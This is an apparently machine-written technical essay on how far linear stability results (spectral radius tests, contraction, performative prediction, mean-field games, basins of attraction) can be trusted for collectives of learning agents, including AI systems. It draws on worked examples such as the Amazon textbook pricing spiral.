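# How Far Linear Stability Results Can Be Trusted for Collectives of Learning Agents

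## What does a linear stability result say, and what does it assume?

Stability theory is the study of what a system does after something pushes it away from rest. A stable system comes back, while an unstable one moves further off, oscillates or ends up somewhere else. The modern theory dates from 1892, when the Russian mathematician A. M. Lyapunov developed methods for arbitrary differential equations. According to Cannon's Oxford lecture notes, *C21 Nonlinear Systems* (2023), few people outside Russia knew his work until about 1960, but it has since become a standard tool of control engineering.

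The same theory applies to a collective, meaning a set of agents whose states or actions affect one another over repeated rounds. The agents may be people, firms, pricing programs or AI systems. A linear stability result is a conclusion about the collective based on a table of numbers showing how strongly each agent reacts to each of the others. Much of its appeal is that it often takes a single calculation. How much it guarantees depends on whether the agents behave as the calculation assumes, and agents that learn often do not.

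### From couplings to a growth factor

Each agent has one number, such as its price, bid or forecast. The list of these numbers at round t is the joint state, x(t). If the next joint state depends only on the current one, a single function F describes how the collective changes: x(t+1) = F(x(t)). A fixed point is a joint state x* that the agents' rules leave unchanged, so F(x*) = x*.

Suppose the collective is moved slightly away from x*, by a deviation d. A coupling is how strongly a change in one agent's number changes another's next number. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of first derivatives of F, and it holds these couplings in a square table with a row for each agent that reacts and a column for each agent it reacts to. Its diagonal entries give the share of its own deviation that each agent carries into the next round. For small deviations, d(t+1) is approximately J times d(t), so after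 t rounds the deviation is roughly J to the power t, applied to the original deviation.

Suppose there are two agents, and each agent's deviation in the next round is half its current deviation plus 0.3 times the other agent's. If both start one unit too high, both are 0.8 units too high after one round and 0.64 after two. If one starts a unit too high and the other a unit too low, each is off by only 0.2 units after one round. For each of these patterns, the matrix multiplies the deviations by a single number, called an eigenvalue, which is 0.8 for the first pattern and 0.2 for the second. Every other deviation is a mixture of the two patterns, so it also dies out, and in the long run it shrinks by a factor of about 0.8 per round. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here 0.8.

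If the cross-coupling rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the eigenvalues become 1.1 and −0.1, and a shared deviation grows by 10% each round. Either agent alone would still halve its error each round, so checking the agents one by one would not reveal the instability.

The general test for discrete rounds is that the spectral radius must be below one. In continuous time, where the deviation obeys dx/dt = Ax, every eigenvalue of A must have a negative real part. Both tests appear in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, the MIT notes by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese. The tests agree because sampling a continuous system once per unit of time gives a growth factor of e^λ for each eigenvalue λ, and the size of e^λ is below one exactly when the real part of λ is negative. They are not interchangeable, though, since an eigenvalue of −3 passes the continuous test but fails the discrete one, where its size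 of 3 is well above the limit of one.

The tests establish asymptotic stability, which means that a state that starts close enough to the fixed point stays close and eventually returns to it. Returning alone is not enough. Dahleh and colleagues give an example in the plane where every trajectory, except one that rests at the origin, ends up at the same point. That point is still unstable, because some states that start right beside it travel all the way round a circle before returning.

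### Two booksellers on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new ones. The cheaper was $1,730,045.91, and Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* lists the other at $2,198,177.95. Eisen watched the page over the following days and worked out how the sellers were setting their prices, which he explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, the seller "profnath" set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, "bordeebook". Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

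Neither rule was foolish by itself. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to slightly undercut other sellers. He suspected that bordeebook owned none and had to charge more so it could buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered one.

Together the two rules multiplied prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684 per full round, or about 27% a day. Ten rounds starting from $2,198,177.95 give a price within fifty dollars of $23,698,655.93, the book's peak on 18 April. If both programs reprice at once, the Jacobian has zeros on its diagonal and the two multipliers off it. Its eigenvalues are ±1.126, so prices grow by a factor of 1.126 per step. A price change takes two such steps to reach the other seller and return, so the growth per round is still 1.126² ≈ 1.268. A spectral radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one step.

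The linear test is exact here because both rules were linear and fixed, so the Jacobian is the same at a price of ten dollars as at ten million. The only fixed point has both prices at zero, and it is unstable. If bordeebook had used a multiplier of 1.001, the product of the two multipliers would have been 0.9993, and the collective would have been stable, but both prices would have fallen slowly towards zero. Stability in this sense means only that the collective settles, which it can do at an outcome that suits nobody.

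On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, evidently because somebody had noticed the problem, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, 1.27059 times as much. No calculation with the matrix could have predicted the drop, because the matrix describes the two pricing rules and profnath had just departed from its rule.

### Lyapunov's indirect method

Most agents follow nonlinear rules. Lyapunov's indirect method, also known as the linearization method, is the theorem that justifies using a Jacobian for them. Near a fixed point, the exact update is d(t+1) = J d(t) + h(d(t)), where h is the nonlinear part of the agents' rules. If F is smooth, the ratio of the size of h to the size of d goes to zero as d goes to zero. By the theorem, if the spectral radius of J is below one, there is a distance r > 0 such that every deviation smaller than r dies out. If any eigenvalue of J is larger than one in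 absolute value, the fixed point is unstable.

Dahleh and colleagues prove the stable half in continuous time. They construct a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory of the linear system at a rate of at least q|d|², where q is a constant that depends on the matrix. The curved part can push the quantity up at a rate of at most 2p|h||d|, where p is another such constant. So the quantity still falls wherever |h|/|d| is less than q/(2p), which must be true close enough to the fixed point. How close depends on h, which the Jacobian leaves out, so two collectives with identical eigenvalues can have very different values of r.

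A linear stability result also applies only to one fixed point, not to the whole system. A pendulum with friction has two fixed points, hanging down and balancing upright. In the version that Dahleh and colleagues analyse, the hanging position is stable because its eigenvalues have real part −0.5, while the upright position is unstable because one of its eigenvalues is about +0.62.

Without friction, the eigenvalues at the bottom are plus and minus i. Their real part is zero, which is exactly on the boundary, where linearization cannot determine stability. An energy argument shows that the frictionless pendulum stays near the bottom without ever coming to rest. Cannon gives a simpler example, dx/dt = −αx|x|, whose linearization at zero is dx/dt = 0 for every α. Yet for positive α the system returns to zero from any starting state, and for negative α it goes to infinity in finite time. On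 the boundary, the linear part neither shrinks nor enlarges a deviation, so the higher-order terms determine stability, however small they are. Similarly, the discrete rules x − x³ and x + x³ both have slope one at zero, but small deviations die out under the first and grow under the second.

An eigenvalue of 0.99 is on the stable side of that boundary, but so close to it that even a small h can outweigh the linear part. The neighbourhood in which the theorem holds may therefore be very small.

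### One point or the whole state space

People use the phrase "spectral radius below one" for claims of different strength. The Jacobian at a fixed point supports only a local claim. For example, a single agent that updates its state x to 0.5x + x³ has a stable fixed point at zero, where the slope is 0.5. A state that starts at 0.70 converges to zero, but one that starts at 0.72 grows without limit. The basin of attraction of zero, the set of starting states that converge to it, ends at about 0.707, where the rule has another fixed point with slope two.

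A gain matrix supports a global claim because each entry is the most that a change in agent j can move agent i, anywhere in the state space. The stability condition is that the matrix's spectral radius is below one. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, generalised this condition to networks of nonlinear systems. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give the most recent version for learning agents. Their agents retrain on data that their own deployed models have altered, as when a credit-scoring model changes how applicants behave. If the spectral radius is below one, repeated retraining converges to a unique equilibrium from any starting point.

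A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other at a guaranteed rate in some fixed measure of distance. The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) contrasts contraction theory with Lyapunov theory, which considers stability with respect to an equilibrium point.

A gain matrix with spectral radius below one makes the collective contract, as Mahrous and Di Pietro prove for their learners, and in a smooth contracting collective the Jacobian at the fixed point also has spectral radius below one. Neither implication can be reversed. The rule 0.5x + x³ passes the Jacobian test at zero but is not a contraction. A collective can also contract and fail the gain test, so failing it does not prove instability. For example, if the two agents that carry over half their deviations react to each other, one with +0.6 and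 the other with −0.6, the opposite signs damp the disturbance, the Jacobian has spectral radius 0.78, and the pair contracts everywhere. But the gain matrix ignores signs, so its spectral radius is 1.1, the same as for two agents that reinforce each other.

A collective may not be globally stable even if its Jacobian has a spectral radius below one at every state. The control theorist La Salle proposed this extension of the local test as a possible condition for global stability. According to *Discrete Symmetric Planar Dynamics* (Alarcón, Castro and Labouriau, 2014), the condition is sufficient for rules with one variable and for polynomial rules with two. It fails for some two-variable rules that are ratios of polynomials, and for some rules with three or more variables. *Periodic orbits of discrete and continuous dynamical systems via Poincaré-Miranda theorem* (2018) proves that a two-variable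 rule that passes the test at every point has a cycle of three states, which it can repeat forever without reaching its fixed point. This can happen because the Jacobian changes from round to round as the collective moves, and a product of matrices can grow even if every factor has a spectral radius below one. A gain matrix avoids this problem because the same matrix bounds every round.

### Why AI researchers want such results

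Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, and the two-agent example above shows what such tests can miss. In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* announced a study of multi-agent risks. The study lists seven risk factors, including "destabilising dynamics", in which agents adapt to one another and create dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability. The foundation added that most of the dynamics in its list had not yet emerged, and asked for methods to detect them before they do. A criterion that could be computed from couplings in advance would be one such method.

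In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues more broadly that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. On this view, red teaming and other evaluations give evidence of safety under particular conditions, while stability analysis and related methods might give guarantees over a wider range of conditions. Perrier responds to the objection that large models have billions of parameters and highly nonlinear dynamics by arguing that control theory has tools for uncertainty as well as for fully specified systems, and that approximate models can still provide useful bounds.

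That reply is reasonable as a research programme, but it does not yet provide a guarantee. The worked example in the same paper treats training as a linear update with Gaussian noise, and the model's behaviour as a known linear readout of its weights. The optimality proof holds for this surrogate. Whether any of it applies to a real system depends on how well the surrogate describes that system.

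### The five premises

Concluding that a collective will settle because the spectral radius is below one requires five assumptions. The first is that the disturbance is small, because the calculation drops the curved part h. The bookseller example did not need this assumption because the booksellers' rules had no curved part, but almost any other collective will.

The stability result applies only over a long horizon. A spectral radius below one ensures that a deviation eventually vanishes, but the deviation may grow in the first few rounds.

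The result assumes that the couplings stay fixed, because the calculation applies the same matrix in every round. Couplings can change even if the agents themselves don't, for instance when a marketplace starts showing sellers each other's prices less often.

The result also assumes that the agents' rules stay fixed. This assumption failed on Amazon on 19 April, and it is the problematic one for learning agents, whose rules change with experience by design. An analyst can sometimes get around this by adding the agents' strategies to the joint state. The learning rule, by which an agent updates its strategy from what it has observed, must then stay fixed instead. Even this assumption may fail if an agent anticipates the others, or knows of the guarantee and exploits it.

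Finally, a linear stability result depends on accurate measurements of the couplings. Eisen could calculate both multipliers from public prices to four digits or more, and because their product was 1.27, a much cruder estimate would have led to the same conclusion. Accuracy matters more near the stability boundary. If one seller's multiplier is 0.9983, the system becomes unstable when the other's exceeds about 1.0017, so an error of 0.2% near that value can reverse the conclusion. When the agents' rules can't be worked out from public data, the entries of J are estimates, and a spectral radius of 0.97 ± 0.05 is too imprecise to show whether the system is stable.

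## Which stability criteria have been proved for learning agents?

Researchers have proved several stability criteria for collectives whose joint state includes what the agents learn, such as their model parameters. Some criteria hold only near a fixed point. Those that hold from every starting state place stricter conditions on the learners.

### One learner that changes its own data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when the bank keeps retraining its model on data that its previous model helped to produce.

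Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. In each round, the learner finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on D(θ) and deploys them. A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point of this rule, meaning that retraining returns the same model.

Whether retraining converges depends on three constants. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The smoothness, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. The strong convexity, γ, is the smallest curvature of the loss, so a larger γ means a sharper minimum.

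Suppose two versions of the model differ by one unit. Their data then differ by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, the retrained models differ by at most εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, each retraining brings the two versions closer, and the learner converges to a unique stable model from any starting point.

None of the three conditions can simply be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss βyθ, where the model θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss is smooth and convex but has no curvature, and unless the model starts at exactly zero, retraining makes it jump between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Such examples prove that convergence can fail without the condition, but not that it always does. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining has no convergence guarantee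 when an assumption is missing.

The result is weaker with finite data. Perdomo and colleagues then need ε below γ/(2β), half the original threshold, and the learner reaches only a small neighbourhood of the stable model. The number of samples the proof requires per round also grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record. If ε times the target accuracy is 0.1 and each record has ten variables, each round requires on the order of ten billion samples.

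A stable model need not be a good one either. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct problems whose only stable model is the worst available. In their example, the data consist of a single value, εθ. If β and γ both equal one, retraining multiplies θ by ε each round, and a deployed model's loss is (0.5 − ε)θ². For ε = 0.8, retraining converges to θ = 0, as the theorem guarantees, but the loss is highest there.

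### Many learners and the reflexivity matrix

Mahrous and Di Pietro extend the threshold to k agents. Agent i deploys a model with parameters w_i, and the list of all k models, w, determines the data that every agent sees. F_i(u; w) is agent i's expected loss from model u on data produced by w. Agent i's best response, B_i(w), is the u that minimises this loss, and in each round all agents switch to their best responses simultaneously.

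The derivation makes two assumptions about each agent i. Its loss must have curvature of at least μ_i in its own parameters, whatever models the other agents deploy. The gradient of its loss must also change by at most a_ij when agent j's model moves by one unit, for every possible choice of models.

Now compare two lists of models, w and w′, to which agent i's best responses are u and u′. The gradient of its loss under w is zero at u, because u is the minimum. Strong convexity then implies that the gradient under w has a size of at least μ_i|u − u′| at the other point, u′. But under w′ the gradient at u′ is zero, so all of the gradient found there under w comes from the change in the data. Gradient sensitivity limits that change to the sum over j of a_ij|w_j − w′_j|. Dividing by μ_i gives

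|B_i(w) − B_i(w′)| ≤ Σ_j (a_ij/μ_i) |w_j − w′_j|.

The ratios a_ij/μ_i form the reflexivity matrix, Γ, which is a gain matrix for retraining. Let d(t) be the vector of distances between two runs of the collective at round t, with one entry per agent. Each entry of d(t+1) is at most the corresponding entry of Γd(t). After t rounds the distances are therefore at most Γ^t d(0), which tends to zero as t grows if the spectral radius of Γ is below one.

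This shows that the two runs converge, but a contraction requires a measure of distance that shrinks in every round. The Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices without negative entries lets us construct one. It guarantees positive weights q, one for each agent, such that every entry of Γq is at most α times the corresponding entry of q, with α below one. If we divide each agent's distance by its weight, the largest result in each round is at most α times the largest in the previous round. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the collective then has a unique equilibrium and converges to it from any starting point.

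If the matrix has rows (0, 1.5) and (0.5, 0), agent 1's best response moves by up to 1.5 units when agent 2's model moves by one, and agent 2's moves by up to 0.5 units when agent 1's model moves by one. The eigenvalues are ±√(1.5 × 0.5), so the spectral radius is 0.866. This is below one, so the pair passes even though one coupling exceeds one. A disturbance passes through the other agent before it returns to the one it came from, and by then it has shrunk to at most 0.75 of its original size.

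Suitable weights are √3 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1 starts in the right place and agent 2 starts one unit off, the largest deviation in successive rounds can be 1, 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 0.5625. The weighted distance falls every round, from 1 to 0.866, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.5625.

This pair fails an earlier criterion, which Narang and colleagues published in 2023. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that for simple quadratic losses, the criterion requires the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) to be below one, and here it is 1.58. The gap between this norm and the spectral radius widens with the number of agents. If 100 agents are arranged in a ring and each responds only to its neighbour, with coupling 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.5 and the Frobenius norm is 5.

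With a single agent, Γ is one number and the criterion reduces to the threshold of Perdomo and colleagues. The multi-player assumptions in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) also reduce to this threshold in this case.

The theorem also requires that the agents' parameters can take any real value, that Γ stays the same from round to round, and that every agent finds its exact best response to the true data distribution. Mahrous and Di Pietro relax the last requirement. If each retraining misses the best response by at most η in the weighted distance, the collective ends up within η/(1 − α) of the equilibrium. This bound is about 7.5η for the pair above and 100η for α = 0.99. Convergence also slows as α approaches 1. Reducing a disturbance to a thousandth of its size takes up to 10 rounds when α is 0.5, 66 when it is 0.9, and 688 when it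 is 0.99. Strong convexity is harder to relax, and the losses of large neural networks generally lack it.

### Above the threshold

Mahrous and Di Pietro describe a spectral radius of one as a phase transition. To show what can go wrong above it, they construct a family of collectives with spectral radius 1 + h and a hidden parameter that is either plus or minus one. The parameter's sign determines which of two points is the equilibrium, and each agent sees only its own noisy signal. The two points are 2Δ/h apart, where Δ is the strength of the hidden signal, so a wrong guess causes a large loss. The noise is so strong that agents need on the order of 1/h rounds to tell the two points apart. Until then, the expected loss of any learning method grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

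This lower bound rules out a general guarantee for collectives above the threshold, but it is narrower than the phrase "phase transition" suggests. With the constant used in the proof, it covers at most 1/(2h) rounds, or 50 at a spectral radius of 1.01, five at 1.1 and less than one at 1.6. It also applies to only one family of collectives, and Mahrous and Di Pietro leave open which others above the threshold are learnable.

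The difficulty also arises below one. The same proof works for a spectral radius of 1 − h, because the two possible equilibria are again 2Δ/h apart and the noise makes them just as hard to distinguish. The convergence theorem does not face this problem only because its agents retrain on exact distributions. Exact retraining does behave differently on either side of one. In this family, a deviation that all agents share is multiplied each round by 1 − h below the threshold, so it shrinks, and by 1 + h above it, so it grows.

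The earlier pair with couplings of +0.6 and −0.6 was stable but failed the test because of its signs. A stable collective can also fail because each entry is a worst case over all possible models. Suppose a single agent's best response moves by 0.3 units for each unit of change in its current model, except between 5 and 6, where it moves by 1.3. The entry is then 1.3, so the agent fails the test, but it converges to zero from every start. From 6, for example, it goes to 2.8 and then to 0.84.

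A designer can make a collective meet the criterion by penalising agents for moving away from a reference model. A quadratic penalty with weight λ_i replaces a_ij/μ_i with a_ij/(μ_i + λ_i), although it usually also moves the equilibrium. Checking the criterion, with or without the penalty, requires estimates of a_ij and μ_i, which are not observed directly.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a weaker form of stability that does not require the sensitivity threshold. It considers no-regret learners, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If losses are bounded, the mixture of all the models that such learners have deployed is approximately stable, however sensitive the data are to the deployed model.

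The current model, however, may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. No single prediction is stable, and full retraining makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. A learner that instead predicts the average of all past outcomes approaches one half, while the outcomes keep switching. Piliouras and Yu proved in 2023 that multi-agent performative prediction can become chaotic when updates are more aggressive.

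### Generative models that train on one another's output

Developers increasingly train generative models on text and images that other models produced. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats such models as a network. In each round, model i fits a mixture of synthetic data, with weight λ_i, and its own real data. A share w_ij of the synthetic data comes from model j.

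Their criterion resembles the reflexivity matrix, since it also divides sensitivity by curvature, but it measures both at a fixed point only. Each model has an amplification factor

b_i = λ_i M_i / (α_i + λ_i(α_i − g_i)).

M_i is the strongest effect that any source model's parameters have on model i's gradient. The curvature of model i's fit to its real data is at least α_i. The term g_i allows for the gap between real and synthetic data and must be smaller than α_i. The matrix with entries b_i w_ij has a spectral radius at least as large as the Jacobian's, so the fixed point is stable if this matrix's spectral radius is below one.

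Wei and colleagues' result is local and assumes that a fixed point exists. The Jacobian changes continuously, so in some neighbourhood of the fixed point it stays close enough to its value there for the collective to contract. The proof doesn't give the size of this neighbourhood, so a developer who knew every b_i and w_ij would still not know whether a given set of pretrained models starts inside it. Mahrous and Di Pietro's agents can start anywhere, but only because their curvature and sensitivity bounds hold everywhere.

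Wei and colleagues work out a case with two models whose real data are centred on 1 and −1. If each model gives the other's output as much weight as its own real data, the fixed point is at 1/3 and −1/3, and the Jacobian there has a spectral radius of 0.5. This is well below 1, so the pair is stable, but the models become much more alike, with the variance between them falling from 1 to 1/9. The result matches the paper's general bound for symmetric networks, under which better-connected networks may lose more of their diversity.

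The paper also relates stability to feedback loops. The spectral radius is at least the geometric mean of the matrix entries around any loop, so one strong loop is enough to fail the stability test. But this is only a lower bound. Weak loops don't guarantee stability, so the bound does not establish Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the strongest loop largely governs it. For example, if ten models each draw equally on the other nine and have amplification factors of 1.35, every entry is 0.15 and so is the geometric mean around every loop, yet the spectral radius is 1.35. More generally, if all the amplification factors are equal, the spectral radius equals that factor on any network, because each model's shares add up to one.

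Wei and colleagues connected four pretrained image generators in four different networks. Each round, every model generated 10,000 images, and the researchers fine-tuned it on a 10,000-image mix of synthetic images and real ones from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Image quality fell as the synthetic share rose. Two networks whose share matrices had the same norm degraded differently, which fits a criterion that combines the network with each model's amplification. The experiments are weak evidence for the threshold itself because quality can also fall while models converge to a stable but worse fixed point.

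### Very large populations

A matrix with a row for each agent is impractical when there are thousands of agents. Mean-field games replace the agents with a continuum of interchangeable players, who each respond only to the population's distribution over possible states. *Variational Contraction Conditions for Iterative Algorithms in Multi-Population Discrete-Time Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Aydın and Başar, 2026) analyses several populations that affect one another. Its algorithm repeatedly computes each population's best policy against the current distributions, then uses those policies to update the distributions.

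Their matrix has one row per population. In population i's row, the entry for each other population is c_i = K_i + L_i K_i/(ρ_i(1 − δ_i)), and the entry for population i itself is 1.5c_i. K_i limits how strongly the distributions affect the players' movements between states, and L_i does roughly the same for their costs. More patient players have a higher discount factor, δ_i, so patience strengthens the coupling. ρ_i is the weight of a regularization penalty that gives each player a unique best policy and makes that policy change smoothly.

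Because the rows have this simple form, Aydın and Başar can state exactly when the spectral radius is below one. With their constants, the condition simplifies to

Σ_i c_i/(1 − c_i/2) < 1, with every c_i below 2.

For N populations with the same c, this requires c to be below 1/(N + 0.5). With c = 0.3, two populations pass but three fail, because each new population adds its full influence to all the others. Stronger regularization lowers c, but never below K, so if two populations with the same c have K = 0.4 or more, regularization cannot make them pass.

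For games that end after T periods, the corresponding matrix has N(T − 1) rows, or 300 for three populations and 101 periods. Instead of calculating its spectral radius, Aydın and Başar search over a single number, r, and one search covers all horizons. Setting r = 1 gives the condition above, so games that end are easier to certify than stationary ones. In both cases the theorem concerns an algorithm that computes an equilibrium, and it describes actual players only if they revise their entire policies simultaneously, as the algorithm does.

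### Contraction theory and monotone games

All the global results above rest on contraction. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues trace contraction theory to Banach and credit Lohmiller and Slotine with pioneering work on dynamical systems. Lohmiller and Slotine's 1998 theorem concerns continuous-time systems, dx/dt = f(x, t). It uses the Jacobian at all points, as *Analytical SLAM Without Linearization* (2015) explains.

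Linearization gives a global result if it shows that small displacements between trajectories shrink everywhere at a rate of at least c, in the same measure of length. The displacement v between two nearby trajectories obeys dv/dt = Jv, where J is the Jacobian at their current position. Two trajectories that are far apart can be joined by a curve made of many such displacements. If all of them shrink at a rate of at least c, the whole curve does too, and the trajectories converge exponentially.

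For ordinary Euclidean length, the test requires every eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2, the symmetric part of the Jacobian J, to be at most −c. *Nonlinear Contraction Tools for Constrained Optimization* (2012) gives the general version, which applies the test after a change of coordinates that may vary with state and time. Checking the eigenvalues of J itself at every state is not enough, as with La Salle's proposed condition.

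Many combinations of contracting systems also contract, and *Cooperative Robot Control and Concurrent Synchronization of Lagrangian Systems* (2007) uses this property to analyse groups of robots. A contracting system can also follow a moving equilibrium. Bullo and colleagues show that its long-run distance from the equilibrium is at most ℓ/c² times the speed at which outside conditions change, where ℓ is the system's sensitivity to those conditions and c is its contraction rate. If ℓ = 1, c = 0.5 and conditions change by 0.1 per unit of time, the long-run distance is at most 0.4. Halving c makes this bound four times as large.

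A similar idea applies to monotone games, where players each pursue their own payoff. In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965), J. B. Rosen considered players who continuously adjust their actions in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. He proved that if the game meets a condition he called diagonal strict concavity, it has a unique equilibrium, which the players reach from any starting point. The condition holds if the Jacobian of these adjustments, with each player's adjustment multiplied by a fixed positive weight, has a symmetric part whose eigenvalues are all negative.

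This test takes account of signs, which a gain matrix ignores. Suppose player 1 chooses x and has payoff −x²/2 + 3xy, while player 2 chooses y and has payoff −y²/2 − 3xy. Their adjustments are −x + 3y and −y − 3x. The coupling coefficients, 3 and −3, cancel in the symmetric part of the Jacobian, which leaves −1 for each player, so the pair spirals in to zero. The reflexivity matrix for the same players has a spectral radius of 3.

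With the same payoffs, this game can be stable or unstable depending on how the players learn, so the gain matrix is not merely too cautious here. Rosen's theorem covers smooth adjustment, but if both players jump to their best responses each round, x becomes 3y and y becomes −3x, and every deviation triples. If they instead move by a fraction s of their gradients each round, they converge only when s is below 0.2.

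### Collectives with two conventions

Some collectives have more than one stable state by design. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and either convention works once everyone follows it. No such collective can be globally contracting. Global contraction requires the distance between any two different starting states to shrink, but a collective that starts at a fixed point stays there, so the distance between two fixed points never changes. This is true for every measure of distance, so no choice of weights or coordinates can make such a collective globally contracting.

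Suppose each agent's preference between two conventions is a number from −1 to 1, and each agent updates its preference to tanh(2m), where m is the current average. This S-shaped function strengthens a weak majority. The collective has two stable fixed points, where all agents are at about 0.96 or all are at about −0.96, and an unstable one at zero. The spectral radius of the Jacobian is 0.17 at both stable points, so the collective returns to them very quickly after small disturbances. At zero the spectral radius is 2, and any gain matrix for the whole state space must account for this larger value.

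A global test therefore fails here even though both conventions are very stable. An analyst can still prove contraction within a region that the collective never leaves. For instance, if all leans start between 0.45 and 1, they stay in that range and any two trajectories approach each other. But this guarantee holds only inside the region, which the analyst must find first.

### May's criterion for large random systems

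All these criteria require knowing the individual couplings, or bounds on them. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), the ecologist Robert May derived a criterion that uses only their statistics. He modeled n species near an equilibrium, each of which would return to it at rate one if left alone. Each species affects any other with probability C, and the strengths of these effects are random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For large n, the system is almost certainly stable if σ√(nC) is below one and almost certainly unstable if it is above one.

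The eigenvalues of such a random matrix fill a disc of radius σ√(nC) around zero. The species' own damping shifts the disc one unit to the left, so the system is stable if the radius is less than one. For agents that act in rounds and carry over none of their own deviation, the disc does not shift, but stability requires every eigenvalue to lie within one unit of zero, so the condition is the same. With C = 0.15 and σ = 0.2, the radius is 0.77 for 100 agents and 1.10 for 200. Adding agents can therefore destabilise a collective unless its couplings become weaker or sparser as it grows.

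The assumption of zero mean matters most for learning agents. In May's model, helpful and harmful effects are equally common and mostly cancel out. Agents that imitate one another or train on the same data may instead have mainly positive couplings. Suppose each pair of 100 agents is connected with probability 0.15, and every coupling is +0.1. Using 0.1 as the typical strength in May's formula gives 0.39, well within the stable range. But each agent responds to about 15 others in the same direction, so a deviation shared by all the agents grows by a factor of about 1.5 per round.

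May also assumed that the couplings are independent, that all species damp their own deviations equally, and that an equilibrium exists. Learning tends to violate independence because agents adjust their responses to the agents they interact with. Even if all these assumptions hold, the criterion gives the probability that a randomly drawn collective is stable, so it cannot establish that a particular collective is stable.

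## How large a disturbance does a local result cover?

Lyapunov's indirect method guarantees recovery from small enough disturbances, but the eigenvalues do not show how small is small enough.

### Same eigenvalues, different basins

In the equation dx/dt = −x + ax³, where a is positive, the first term pulls x back to zero and the second pushes it away. The eigenvalue at zero is −1 for every a, so small deviations always die out at the same rate. The two terms balance at x = 1/√a, and if x starts beyond this tipping point, it goes to infinity in finite time. The tipping point is at 1 when a = 1 but at 0.1 when a = 100. The eigenvalue at the tipping point is 2 for every a, so even the eigenvalues at all the fixed points are not enough to work out how wide the basin is.

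In any system, no formula that uses only eigenvalues can give the width of the basin. Eigenvalues are rates per unit of time, so they stay the same if an analyst switches to different units for x, while the width changes.

In larger systems, linear stability can rise as the basin shrinks. *Deeper but smaller* (2023) examines networks of oscillators that can settle into many regular patterns. Adding interactions among three or more oscillators at once makes these patterns linearly more stable, but their basins shrink dramatically because many new stable states appear and take up the space. *Moderate Higher-Order Interactions Enhance Stability While Preserving Basin Structure* (2025) estimates basins by simulating 160,000 random starting states, and finds a range of moderate couplings in which linear stability rises while the basins barely change. So an analyst can't infer a basin's size from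 the eigenvalues, even roughly.

### The boundary between two outcomes

The edge of a basin is usually a curve when the joint state has two numbers and a surface when it has more. It often passes through a saddle, a fixed point that attracts the state along some directions and repels it along others. The states that converge to the saddle form its stable manifold. In continuous time, trajectories never cross, so if the stable manifold divides the state space in two, a collective that starts on one side stays there.

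Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, use this idea to model people who repeatedly choose between doing a task themselves and giving it to an AI system. A person's state consists of a skill level, θ, and the share of tasks they delegate, p, both between 0 and 1:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

People's skill rises when they practice and decays when they delegate, and Δ sets the strength of the decay. They delegate more to the AI whenever its expected loss, (1 − θ_a)², is below their own, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

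With Δ = 2, a person who always delegates a third of their tasks settles at a skill of 0.5 from any starting skill between 0 and 1. If the AI's skill is also 0.5 and people can adjust how much they delegate, this state becomes a saddle. For κ = 3, deviations from it shrink at a rate of 0.69 along one direction and grow at 0.36 along another. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the saddle's stable manifold is a rising curve from no skill and no delegation to full skill and full delegation. Everyone who starts above the curve ends up delegating everything and losing their skill, while everyone who starts below it ends up fully skilled and delegating nothing.

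For example, a person with skill 0.4 who starts by delegating 20% of tasks becomes fully skilled, while one who starts at 30% loses all skill. If the AI's skill is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the person who starts at 20% loses all skill too. Huang and Vishnoi prove the general result that a more capable AI enlarges the basin of the low-skill outcome. Performance gives little early warning, because delegating to a better AI improves results at first.

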